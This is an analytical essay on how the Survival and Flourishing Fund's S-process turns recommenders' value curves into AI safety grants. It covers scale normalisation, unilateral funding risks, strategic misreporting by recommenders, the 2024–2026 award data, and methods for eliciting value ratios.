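Turn-taking can leave a project unfunded even when every evaluator ranks it second. Suppose A values the first dollar to T at 10, to a summer course for students at 9, and to G at zero, while B values G at 10, the course at 9, and T at zero. Each funds their own favourite first, so if money is short the course gets nothing, even though its average value is 9 and the averages for T and G are 5.

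The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender whose curves average the real recommenders' curves, would start with the course. It directed about a tenth of the money recommended in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it recommended $70,000 for Pour Demain, a European think tank for which none of the real recommenders recommended any money.

Averaging evaluators' curves requires a common scale, but taking turns does not. Averaging the raw curves of A and B gives first-dollar values of 15 for T and 42 for G. Out of $400,000, G gets about $285,000 and T gets about $115,000. If A first multiplies every number by ten, which doesn't change A's opinions, both averages become 60. T then gets $240,000 and G gets $160,000.

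For the 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund described an equally weighted average of all the recommenders' utility functions. If the app averaged these functions as entered, the recommender who entered the largest numbers had the most influence. B could gain even more by multiplying every number by ten, which would raise G's grant to $311,000, almost the $314,000 that G would get if B alone controlled the money.

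The 2025 announcement describes an average weighted to give each recommender equal influence. This may have been a correction or just a more exact description of the same method. The announcement doesn't define influence, and there are several reasonable ways to equate two people's scales. For A and B they give different grants:

| What A and B must have in common | T gets | G gets |
|---|---|---|
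| Nothing (raw numbers) | $115,000 | $285,000 |
| The value of a saved dollar, if A enters 5 for it and B enters 20 | $176,000 | $224,000 |
| The total value of fully funding both projects | $201,000 | $199,000 |
| The value of their favourite project's first dollar | $224,000 | $176,000 |
| The variance of their two first-dollar values | $240,000 | $160,000 |

Every row preserves the ratios that A and B gave, but T's grant in the last row is more than twice its grant in the first. G gets more money than T in the first two rows and less in the other three.

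Averaging grants instead of curves would also avoid the common scale. With sole control of $400,000, A would give T $375,000 and B would give it $86,000, so T would get the average, about $230,000. But averaging grants brings back the problem with second choices. If both recommenders would spend a small budget entirely on their favourites, the summer course would get nothing.

### Why no scale is neutral

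Welfare economists face the same difficulty when they try to add up the wellbeing of different people. A person's choices show which of two things they prefer, and their choices between gambles can show how strongly, but neither shows whether a coat does more for one person than a meal does for another. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons rest on value judgements rather than observation. In the standard theory, multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves every prediction about that person unchanged, but it changes the sum of two people's utilities.

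Unlike the people in that problem, recommenders are estimating how much good a grant does in the world rather than reporting their own satisfaction, so they could in principle use the same unit. If A and B both measured how much each grant reduced the probability of an AI catastrophe, B's larger numbers would mean that B expected the grants to do more good, and a raw average would be appropriate. This would require recommenders to enter honest estimates across several orders of magnitude, which nobody did in 2021, according to Mowshowitz.

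The value of a saved dollar is a more practical unit, because recommenders can already enter it under "hold". But recommenders disagree about that value too. If A came to expect transformative AI sooner and halved the value of a saved dollar, A's other numbers would double relative to it. T's grant in the table would rise from $176,000 to $224,000 even though A's opinion of T relative to G hadn't changed.

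Normalising by range sets the distance between the worst and best options to be the same for every recommender. If the worst option is a grant that achieves nothing, this assumes that each recommender's favourite does equal good per dollar. The favourite of a recommender who has found nothing exceptional gets the same top score as the favourite of one who has found something extraordinary. The results also depend on projects outside the comparison. If A came across a third project worth 100 on A's own scale, T's normalised value would fall from 1 to 0.1, though A had learned nothing new about T.

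Normalising by variance gives everyone's values the same spread, so a single outlier usually matters less. This method assumes that evaluators differ in how they write numbers, not in how much they think projects differ. It therefore magnifies small differences for an evaluator who thinks most projects are about equally good, and compresses the differences for one who correctly sees that they are enormous.

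Both rules can build in an assumption that determines the choice between technical and governance work. Suppose evaluator A knows only technical projects and evaluator B knows only governance projects. Normalising by range then gives the best technical project and the best governance project the same value, whatever each would achieve.

### When one enthusiast is enough

Turn-taking lets a recommender fund a project that all the others think is harmful. Philosophers call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, and each sometimes misjudges its value, the action happens if even one of them is too optimistic.

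Adding recommenders raises the chance that at least one of them mistakes a harmful project for a good one. Suppose each recommender has a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, and their errors are independent. With six recommenders, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. With twelve, the number in 2024 and in 2025, it is 72 per cent. These figures overstate the danger, because a mistaken recommender must also prefer the project to every other use of the money, and colleagues can raise objections first.

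The fund accepts this risk deliberately. Its 2025 announcement warns that the recommendations don't especially represent the group's average opinion. Requiring broad agreement would block harmful projects, but it would also block good projects that few people understand. The effect of requiring even one more supporter depends on how widely recommenders recognise a project's value:

| Project | Chance that each of six recommenders supports it | Chance of at least one supporter | Chance of at least two |
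|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Excellent and conventional | 60% | over 99% | 96% |
| Excellent and unusual | 20% | 74% | 34% |

Requiring two supporters would stop most of the harmful projects and hardly affect the excellent conventional ones, but it would also block more than half of the excellent unusual projects that one supporter could have funded. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how many projects of each kind apply and how much harm the bad ones do. If G's rules would be hard to repeal, the case for requiring a second supporter is stronger for them than for a reversible experiment.

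The Synthetic Mean Recommender doesn't solve this problem. It can add money to projects with wide support, but it can't cancel money that a real recommender gives. It can also fund a disputed project itself. In 2025, at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but $108,000 of the recommended money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. If strong disapproval still counts as zero, one or two strong supporters can keep the average high enough for a grant.

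Turn-taking can make everyone worse off when recommenders consider each other's preferred projects harmful. Suppose recommender A thinks project T does 10 units of good and project G does 12 units of harm, while recommender B thinks T does 12 units of harm and G does 10 units of good. Turn-taking funds both projects, which each recommender considers 2 units worse than funding neither. They could agree to return the money, but the simulation won't produce that agreement.

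Separate donors would face the same problem without a shared process. Mowshowitz has pointed out that recommenders working separately mostly wouldn't have noticed such conflicts. The S-process at least gives B a chance to object before A's money goes out. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* keeps the freedom to fund disputed projects and defends it on these grounds. Habryka wants people with strongly opposed worldviews to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of whatever they agree on.

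### Leaving the shared favourite to someone else

Under turn-taking, a recommender gains nothing by multiplying all their numbers by the same factor, but can gain by misreporting the order of projects. Suppose A and B each have $200,000 to direct, and both think a $200,000 summer course is the best project. A's second choice is T, and B's is G. For simplicity, assume that every project's curve stays flat until the project is fully funded.

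| | B reports the course honestly | B enters zero for the course |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports the course honestly** | Course $200,000, T $100,000, G $100,000 | Course $200,000, T nothing, G $200,000 |
| **A enters zero for the course** | Course $200,000, T $200,000, G nothing | Course nothing, T $200,000, G $200,000 |

If both are honest, they split the cost of the course and each have $100,000 left for their second choices. If only A hides an interest in the course, B pays for all of it and A has another $100,000 for T. But if both hide their interest, the project they both think is best gets nothing. A has an even stronger motive to hide if A thinks G is harmful, because B's payment for the course leaves nothing for G.

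*Lightcone Commons* has an explicit rule that evaluators and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and the first wants a project to receive $100,000 while the second wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the rest, so the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. This is fair if both report honestly, but if the first pretends to have no interest, the first pays nothing and the second pays the full $150,000.

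Hiding is risky, however. *SFF is very suboptimal* explains that the fund sets the total budget and each recommender's share only at the very end, and complains that this makes grants hard to predict. The same uncertainty makes it harder for recommenders to rely on each other's money, since A may leave the course for B to fund and then find that B has only $50,000 to direct.

Recommenders also have reputations to protect. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz says people can game the process somewhat, but not without being obvious, which defeats the purpose. On the new platform, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order by default. Evaluators also earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, so losing funders' trust would cost them income.

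Gaming is harder to detect when an honest recommender could have given the same number. A recommender should give a lower value to a project that would get the money from an outside donor anyway. A free-rider gives a project a lower value because another recommender will pay for it. In both cases the curve starts low, and the recommender can truthfully write that the project is excellent but doesn't need this dollar. To tell the two cases apart, a funder has to ask whether the other money depends on someone else in the round.

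Mowshowitz reported that recommenders in 2021 tried to cooperate even though they had many opportunities to act strategically. He felt most tempted to do so when someone else was considering a grant he thought was harmful. This is encouraging, but it is one participant's account of six people who talked for hours and might have wanted to be invited back. Cooperation will be harder to maintain on a platform that lets evaluators take part without meeting one another.

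### The judgement hidden in the funder's weights

Turn-taking doesn't compare A's numbers with B's, but the funder still has to decide how much to trust each evaluator, which in the example determines how the money is split between T and G. Suppose the funder values A's first dollar at 2 and B's at 1, with both curves falling in a straight line to zero at $400,000. A then directs $267,000, all of it to T, and B directs $133,000, all of it to G. The funder may have meant only that A writes clearer notes, but T still gets twice as much as G.

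The choice of recommenders also affects the allocation. If the funder trusts everyone equally and invites four people with A's views and one with B's, T gets $320,000 and G gets $80,000. Mowshowitz recalled that Tallinn sought a variety of perspectives for the 2021 panel and used some randomness. The definition of variety still affects how much money each field is likely to get.

The funder can see these effects because the app simulates many ways of dividing trust, but they are harder for outsiders to see. The 2024 and 2025 announcements list recommended amounts by track (a panel of three or six recommenders) rather than by individual, and they omit the funder's curves. Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect other people's anonymity, so an outsider could learn how A values T and G without learning how much A's opinion counted.

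Judging evaluators may also take funders much less time than judging projects. *Lightcone Commons* suggests about 10 hours for funders who don't already trust any of the evaluators, which they can spend reading evaluations and watching debates, and 50 hours for those who want to choose projects directly. However, a funder with a technical background may find a technical evaluator's reasoning easier to follow and therefore trust that evaluator more.

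A related concern is whether AI safety grantmakers have expertise in political advocacy. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had recently decided not to fund, reviewed public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. To count as an expert, a person needed the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government, including at least one role that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. Research on AI governance didn't count toward this.

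The census found one clear advocacy expert, five possible ones and ten people with some incidental political experience. Counting each possible expert as half a person and each member of the incidental group as 15 per cent of one gave the equivalent of five experts. The census also found 15 people whose background was mainly in academic-style research. Adding half of each possible expert and half of each of three people from the incidental group brought the researchers to 19, or almost four for every advocacy expert. This ratio already allows for positions that Longview was still trying to fill.

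The author argues that this imbalance helps explain why funders support about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. People find it easier to appreciate work like their own, and grantmakers often know the researchers they fund. The author thinks outside advisers don't solve the problem, because many are junior and a grantmaker can ignore them with little consequence, and wants funders to hire experienced advocates as full staff members. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ranks above average for political expertise, but the author thinks it should add a recommender who knows Washington well.

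Researchers outnumber political experts however the five borderline cases are weighted. The ratio is about 2.2 to 1 if all five count as political experts and about 8.6 to 1 if all five count as researchers. But this ratio doesn't establish bias. Funders who sincerely believed research was more useful would both hire researchers and fund research, and the supply of strong applications could also affect what they fund. The census also leaves out anonymous recommenders, including half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders in 2024.

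The census also does not directly compare technical with governance work, since it counts governance researchers as researchers. The concern it supports applies most clearly to G's later stages, when someone has to persuade a legislature to adopt the audit rules. A panel of researchers might understand the draft well and still misjudge its chance of becoming law.

Turn-taking gives such a panel some protection that averaging or voting might not. With four recommenders like A and one like B, G gets $80,000, but it would get only $25,000 if the majority's preferences decided the whole budget. One recommender who understands policy can fund a project without persuading the rest, provided that the funder invites that person and lets them allocate enough money.

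The census author also proposes that funders write down their criteria and assign points to each, with grantmakers free to override the total if they explain why. The author used such rubrics to evaluate homelessness services for funding. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Those programmes all provided similar services, whereas a rubric for T and G would have to specify how many points a working detection method earns compared with a clause in a bill. That would be hard to get right, but it would let people dispute the relative values as well as the funder's choice of recommenders.

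## What the S-process rounds of 2024 to 2026 show

Recommenders mostly keep their curves private, so outsiders have to learn about them from the resulting grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.01 million in 2024 and $34.33 million in 2025. It planned to announce its 2026 Main Round in September, but no results were easy to find in early October, so 2024 and 2025 are the latest rounds with awards to compare.

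### Three panels and one pool of applications

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its Main Track. The Main Track has six recommenders and the other two have three each. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power now. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that each value tends to be championed by one side of politics, so a panel that looks for consensus may neglect both.

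Applicants can flag an application for a track, but any recommender can evaluate any eligible application, so all twelve could evaluate both Project T and Project G. In 2025, applications flagged for fairness, or for both fairness and freedom, received $14.31 million. Fairness Track recommenders can have directed at most $1.8 million of that.

| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
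|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $3–10M | $11.78M | $6–12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | $1–3M | $3.29M | $2–4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | $1–3M | $2.26M | $2–4M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $1.69M | none | $3.58M |

The Freedom Track's share of the money rose from 17 per cent to 41 per cent. Its recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each in 2025, compared with $2.5 million each for the Main Track and $0.6 million each for the Fairness Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't explain the change. Tallinn may have come to trust the Freedom Track recommenders more, since at least two of the three had also served in 2024, or they may have found more projects worth funding. He was free to depart from the estimates and change the split after seeing the evaluations, which is harder for a funder that has already assigned its money to programmes.

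### How much went to technical and governance work

The fund doesn't label its grants as technical or governance, so totalling them requires a rule. One workable rule goes by each recipient's main recent work:

- Technical recipients mainly study or build AI systems, develop alignment theory, or train people to do so. METR and FAR AI, a research laboratory, are examples.
- Governance recipients mainly work on AI policy, law, standards or the conduct of AI companies. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, is an example.
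- Recipients count as both if they do a lot of each, or if they build technical demonstrations for policymakers, as Palisade Research does.
- Everything else is other, including biosecurity, forecasting, journalism, community infrastructure and recipients that are hard to place.

Applied to the 88 awards of 2025, the rule gives these totals in millions of dollars, with small differences due to rounding:

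| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (18 awards) | 1.41 | 3.24 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 6.12 |
| Governance (27) | 4.86 | 6.60 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 13.79 |
| Both (5) | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 2.37 |
| Other (38) | 7.90 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 12.06 |

Governance work received about 2.3 times as much money as technical work. The ratio was 3.4 among Main Track recommenders and 2.0 among Freedom Track recommenders, while the Synthetic Mean Recommender's allocation was almost even. But that even split depends on one grant to FAR AI, which made up $676,000 of that recommender's $1.10 million for technical work.

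The overall ratio of governance to technical funding depends most on how two organizations are classified, though governance stays ahead in each case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) became known for alignment theory, but it has prioritized policy and public communication since 2024, so it counts as governance. Moving it to the technical row would make the Freedom Track's split almost even and lower the overall ratio to 1.6. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of how AI might develop, so it counts as other. Moving its $2.0 million to governance would raise the ratio to 2.6.

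As a partial check, the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted recipients by the problem they work on and estimated that $29.4 million went to AI (range $28.2 million to $30.6 million) and $2.6 million to biosecurity. That suggests about $7 million of the "other" row paid for AI work that was neither technical nor governance under the rule above.

These totals also depend on the mix of applications and on other donors, so they don't show that recommenders thought governance work was 2.3 times as valuable. If recommenders expected Coefficient Giving to pay for a good technical project anyway, they had reason to lower that project's curve. Recommenders also work from the funder's stated priorities. Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender that year, summarises these for applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Reducing the risk of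 extinction from AI comes first, and Tallinn divides the work into restrictive and constructive efforts. The restrictive ones include certification of large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and global off switches. A recommender who took that list seriously would have a reason to favour G before reading either proposal, although T could fit among the constructive efforts.

### Why a zero is not a low valuation

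Some grants came almost entirely from one track:

| 2025 recommendation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

PIBBSS supports research on intelligence in natural and artificial systems, and SecureDNA screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The results don't establish that Freedom Track recommenders valued MIRI 34 times as highly as Main Track recommenders did, or that Main Track recommenders saw no value in GovAI, although a first reading suggests both.

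Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest at the start, so presumably these two couldn't send it money and MIRI's $46,000 reflects the views of at most four people.

GovAI's zero could have come from the turn-taking, because other recommenders may have funded it first. Suppose Recommender A is alone in the round with $400,000. A's curves then allocate $25,000 to G. If Recommender B joins with another $400,000, B has put about $360,000 into G by the time A would have turned to it. The next dollar to G is then worth 0.4 to A, compared with 4 for T, so A gives G nothing. A's opinion of G is the same in both cases, but the published figure falls from $25,000 to zero.

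A small budget has a similar effect. With only $200,000, A gives everything to T, and would do so even if A valued G's first dollar at 6 instead of 4. To infer a low valuation from a zero, an outsider would need to know how much money the recommender had and what the project had already received.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender's $431,000 for GovAI is weak evidence that GovAI had wider support than the track figures suggest. A curve averaged over twelve people has to stay fairly high to justify that much money, so either many recommenders saw some value in GovAI or a few saw a great deal, and the figures don't show which. Still, in 2024 The Future Society, which works on AI policy, received $97,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and nothing from any real recommender. A year later, Freedom Track recommenders directed $336,000 to it.

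### Where the next dollars would have gone

The closest public view of the curves is a simulation published after the 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) showed other donors where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone.

| | 2025 recommendation | From a further $5M | From a further $15M |
|---|---|---|---|
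| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $110,000 | $290,000 |

METR would have received twice as much as GovAI from the first $5 million and five and a half times as much from the next $10 million ($990,000 compared with $180,000).

These dollar amounts don't measure value, though. When A has spent $400,000 on T and G, the next dollar to each is worth 3.75, but another $100,000 would add $37,500 to T and $62,500 to G because G's curve falls more slowly. METR's larger share likewise suggests that some recommenders thought it could absorb much more money before the next dollar was worth no more than a dollar to other available grants. GovAI's curves may have started higher and fallen faster.

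The second scenario also required extrapolation, because Tallinn had drawn his curves for the recommenders only far enough to cover the first $5 million. The fund divided the remaining $10 million among recommenders in proportion to his curves for the round, and each recommender's own curves then determined the grants. METR's $990,000 therefore depends on the assumption that Tallinn would have kept trusting the recommenders in roughly the same proportions. It also depends on parts of the recommenders' curves that they had little reason to draw carefully, since the money was unlikely to reach that far.

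The simulation gives another reason not to treat a zero award as a judgment that an applicant has no value. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence doesn't appear among the 2025 awards, but it would have received $360,000 of the next $5 million. It may have narrowly missed the cut, or Tallinn may have removed it when he adjusted the final amounts by hand. The awards alone don't distinguish it from an applicant that every recommender thought was useless.

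### What matching pledges do to a valuation

In 2025 the fund began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges. Applicants chose a deadline and a rate from 0.25 to 4, the number of dollars Tallinn would give for each dollar from outside donors. The published list has 29 pledges worth $8.83 million. MIRI could claim all of its $1,392,000 by raising the same amount elsewhere. GovAI chose a rate of 0.25, so it had to raise $2.78 million to claim all of its $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so it had to raise $90,000 to claim all of its $270,000.

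How much a pledge should raise an applicant's evaluation depends on what the outside donors would otherwise do with their money. Suppose A values T's next dollar at 4, and T chooses a rate of 0.25, so each dollar from Tallinn comes with four from other people. If those people would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, Tallinn's dollar brings T five dollars and could be worth up to 20. If they would have given it to T anyway, or to an equally good project, the pledge adds nothing and Tallinn's dollar is still worth 4.

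None of this concerns the quality of T's research. But if G asks for a plain grant and A values its next dollar at 10, the assumption about outside donors decides which project goes first. The fund's announcement doesn't give the formula. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's two largest grants in 2025 went to FAR AI and GovAI, which had both chosen the rate of 0.25, so their pledges may have helped. But Lightcone Infrastructure chose the same rate and received only $40,000 from the recommender, and the Effective Institutions Project, which also chose it, received nothing.

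Pledges also make the award figures harder to compare. About 92 per cent of GovAI's $756,000 depended on finding other donors, while SecureBio's $754,000 contained no pledge. A governance group that wants to show it doesn't depend on one donor may value a pledge for its own sake, but one with a bill in front of a legislature would probably prefer cash.

### Would another year have produced the same grants?

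If the awards measured the value of each organisation well, an organisation that did well in 2024 should usually have done well in 2025. Thirty-four of the 80 recipients of 2024 received money again for recognisably the same work. Ranking them by total award in each year gives a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order in both years and 0 would mean no relationship. That is a weak relationship, and some of the individual changes are enormous:

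| Total recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |
| Simon Institute | $364,000 | $400,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 |
| MATS | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |

Much of this could have happened without any misjudgment, because the value of an additional dollar should change when circumstances do. The budget grew by 81 per cent and the applicants changed. MIRI had new work to fund, and a group like MATS may have found other donors. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reports more high-quality applications than in 2024, many from organisations outgrowing the recommenders' ability to support them.

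The recommenders changed as well, but keeping the same recommenders doesn't seem to explain which grants were stable. No named member of the 2024 Main Track panel appears among the named members in 2025, although both panels also included anonymous people. The track still gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similar amounts in both years, $388,000 and then $402,000. In the Freedom Track, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served in both years, and only some grants were stable. The track directed $352,000 to the AI Futures Project in 2024 and $361,000 in 2025, and its grant to the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, went from $213,000 to $211,000. But its grant to MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1,561,000, and its grant to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group rose from $12,000 to $689,000.

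Some of the instability probably comes from hurried judgement. Mowshowitz says he had to rely heavily on heuristics in both years, and a recommender working that way might draw quite different curves for the same application on a different day.

A better test would give the same applications to two panels in the same year and keep the panels apart. The fund came close to this in 2023, when it and Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme that Habryka launched that year, ran S-processes at the same time. The two had different recommenders but similar pools of applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, and the fund's own round recommended $9.16 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

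But the organisers settled Lightspeed's amounts first and entered them into the fund's simulation, to avoid giving too much to applicants to both. This was sensible for Tallinn, but it spoiled the comparison. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience received $339,900 through Lightspeed and nothing through the fund. The second panel may have disagreed with the first, or it may have agreed and seen that Lightspeed had already provided the money. A second donor, the Future of Life Institute, made the figures even harder to interpret. It gave $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, while Tallinn's part of the fund's round recommended $60,000.

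The 2026 round may allow a slightly better comparison. Scott Alexander, who was on the Main Track panel in 2024, announced in *Open Thread 428* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he would evaluate grants for the fund again. His 2024 and 2026 curves for the same organisations would show how far one person's valuations move in two years, and the fund's rules would let him publish the curves.

### Theme rounds take the comparison away

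The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026. For the first time it has separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. The last covers technologies that improve people's own bodies and minds. Each of these rounds is due to distribute $2 million to $4 million, and the fund expects to announce the results by the end of November.

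Theme rounds work differently from tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will choose recommenders with expertise in each theme, and only they will see that theme's applications. No recommender will compare a carbon-capture company in the climate round with Project T in the Main Round. Tallinn pays for both rounds and decides roughly how much each theme should get before the recommenders draw their curves. The simulation can find the best use of $3 million for the climate, but it can't show whether the last $500,000 of that would do more good in AI safety.

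In 2025 recommenders did make comparisons this wide. Main Track recommenders sent $559,000 that could have gone to AI projects to Ovelle Bio, the biotechnology company that at least two recommenders disowned. Their disagreement was visible because they took part in the same round. If a similar company applies to the self-enhancement round, the people who would rather have funded AI safety won't be on the panel to register their disagreement.

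The fund has a good reason to accept this. It wants to support work that earlier rounds tended to pass over, and a panel chosen mainly for its knowledge of AI would probably keep passing over animal welfare. Recommenders who read applications about carbon capture, farm animals and neural networks would also know less about each. Theme rounds therefore share the advantages and the main defect of programme areas. The fund had tried the format once before, in 2024, with a $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. T and G are unaffected as long as both stay in the Main Round.

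### A recommender's complaints about the 2026 round

While the 2026 round was still under way, one of its Main Track recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal*. The author approves of the basic idea, in which recommenders with different views compete for the funder's trust and each funds what they think is best, but argues that the fund carries it out badly. The author guessed that the grants would achieve somewhat more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Tallinn hadn't yet made his decisions, so the guess was based on past rounds and the design of the process.

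Several of the complaints raise doubts about whether the curves show what they appear to show. One is that recommenders neglect runway, or how long an organisation's existing money will last. Suppose T has enough cash for 18 months and G has enough for two months. An extra dollar may keep G's team together, but at T it will sit in the bank for a year. A recommender who judges both projects correctly but overlooks their bank balances will draw G's curve too low. The author blames the software, which doesn't make runway prominent, and the lack of training, since most recommenders have never done the job before. Nobody at the fund follows applicants from year to year either, and recommenders don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about them.

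The author also doesn't think they read a single application in full, because the applications were so long, and says recommenders often worked from AI summaries. The fund had asked recommenders to glance at 150 to 200 applications in one hour and score their interest in each from 0 to 4. That allows about 20 seconds per application, so a project that is hard to explain could miss its chance of a careful reading.

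Applicants also wait five months from the deadline to the funding decision, and the main round runs only once a year. The delay probably hurts governance projects like G more than projects like T. If a legislature will vote on audit rules in July, money that G applied for in April and receives in September is too late. T's researchers could usually still start in September, losing only the months they waited.

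Ethan replied for the fund with corrections. He wrote that recommenders did divide up the applications, using tools in the app to claim the ones they wanted to investigate, and that the fund does interview its users. He argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention away from the careful ones. He also pointed out that the fund's quick grants had distributed money earlier, with more than $8 million approved in April and May 2026. That partly answers the complaint about delay, and G might have received some of that money in time for the vote.

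Ethan was less able to dispute the author's complaint that the app regularly deleted edits. The app's log showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text, and all four were the author's. He also confirmed that recommenders had only about 120 proposals to review in 2025, and that the required work had otherwise stayed the same.

The author predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall. Two participants have responded publicly. One endorsed the whole post but withheld his main concern because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September. The other, Mowshowitz, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the specific criticisms are valid and that the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications. He still thinks well of the fund overall, and found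 the opportunities so much better than before that he would happily have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round had available.

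## Asking evaluators how many times more valuable one project is than another

An S-process recommender has to draw a curve for every project. Estimating how many times more valuable Project T is than Project G requires much less. The evaluator doesn't need a unit, because "five times" means the same whether they are thinking of lives saved or reduced risk of catastrophe. With enough of these estimates, an analyst can place all the projects on one scale.

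The answers usually compare whole projects rather than the value of the next dollar given to each, so a funder still has to take the projects' costs into account. T costs one and a half times as much as G, so if an evaluator says T is five times as valuable, that implies T provides more than three times as much value per dollar.

### Three answers that conflict

Suppose a third proposal, Project H, is a $200,000 fellowship for people new to AI safety. An evaluator says that T is worth five times as much as G, and that G is worth four times as much as H. These answers imply that T is worth 20 times as much as H, but when asked to compare T and H directly, the evaluator says T is worth eight times as much.

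The usual remedy is to find the values *v* that come closest to all three answers. If *r* is the stated ratio between projects *i* and *j*, the analyst minimises the sum over all pairs of

(log(*v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ) − log *r*ᵢⱼ)².

With logarithms, an answer that is double what it should be counts as much as one that is half what it should be. When the evaluator has compared every pair once, each project's value is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the projects, including its ratio of 1 to itself. T's value is the cube root of 1 × 5 × 8, or 3.42. G's is 0.93 and H's is 0.31.

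| | Direct answer | Implied by the other two | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T to G | 5 | 2 | 3.7 |
| G to H | 4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| T to H | 8 | 20 | 10.9 |

The fitted ratios agree with each other (apart from rounding), and each lies between the direct answer and the implied one.

The gap between 20 and 8 is a factor of 2.5. If the three answers contain independent errors of similar size, each is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7, though one triangle is very little data. An error that size is too small to reverse the choice of T over G here, but it could if the answers were closer to the price ratios. With answers of 1.8, 4 and 2.9, the conflict is just as large, but the fitted ratio of T to G is 1.3, which makes G the better buy.

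A small conflict doesn't rule out bias. Suppose the evaluator underrates G by a factor of three in every comparison. The ratio of T to G is then three times too high and the ratio of G to H is three times too low, so their product is still correct. Checks of this kind therefore can't detect a consistent bias against one project, or against governance work in general.

### Sempere's two experiments

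Nuño Sempere ran two early tests for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which develops methods and software for estimation. In the first, reported in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers in the effective altruism community to compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent an hour or two using an app that showed two works at a time, and entered how many times more valuable one was than the other. The app chose the pairs so that nobody could prefer work A to B, B to C and C to A.

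Participants could still contradict themselves about how much more valuable one work was than another. One participant, Misha Yagudin, gave a chain of comparisons that implied one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Elsewhere in the data, one chain of comparisons between two works gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000.

The six researchers mostly agreed on the order of the works but not on how many times more valuable one was than another. The narrowest range between the best and worst works was 5.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 100,000. The widest was 12.6, a factor of about four trillion. S-process recommenders in 2021 kept their values within one order of magnitude, so the form of the question probably affects the spread. However, Sempere's works also differed far more than a typical set of grant applications.

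Gavin Leech, who took part, defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue a thousand times less important and made a thousand times fewer new points. Others can at least dispute this argument, for example by replying that most of the book's readers did nothing with it, or that a new point isn't worth the same in every work. Another participant, Linch Zhang, doubted that he had useful intuitions, because the effect of research depends on whether a few specific things happened, such as a funder changing a decision after reading it.

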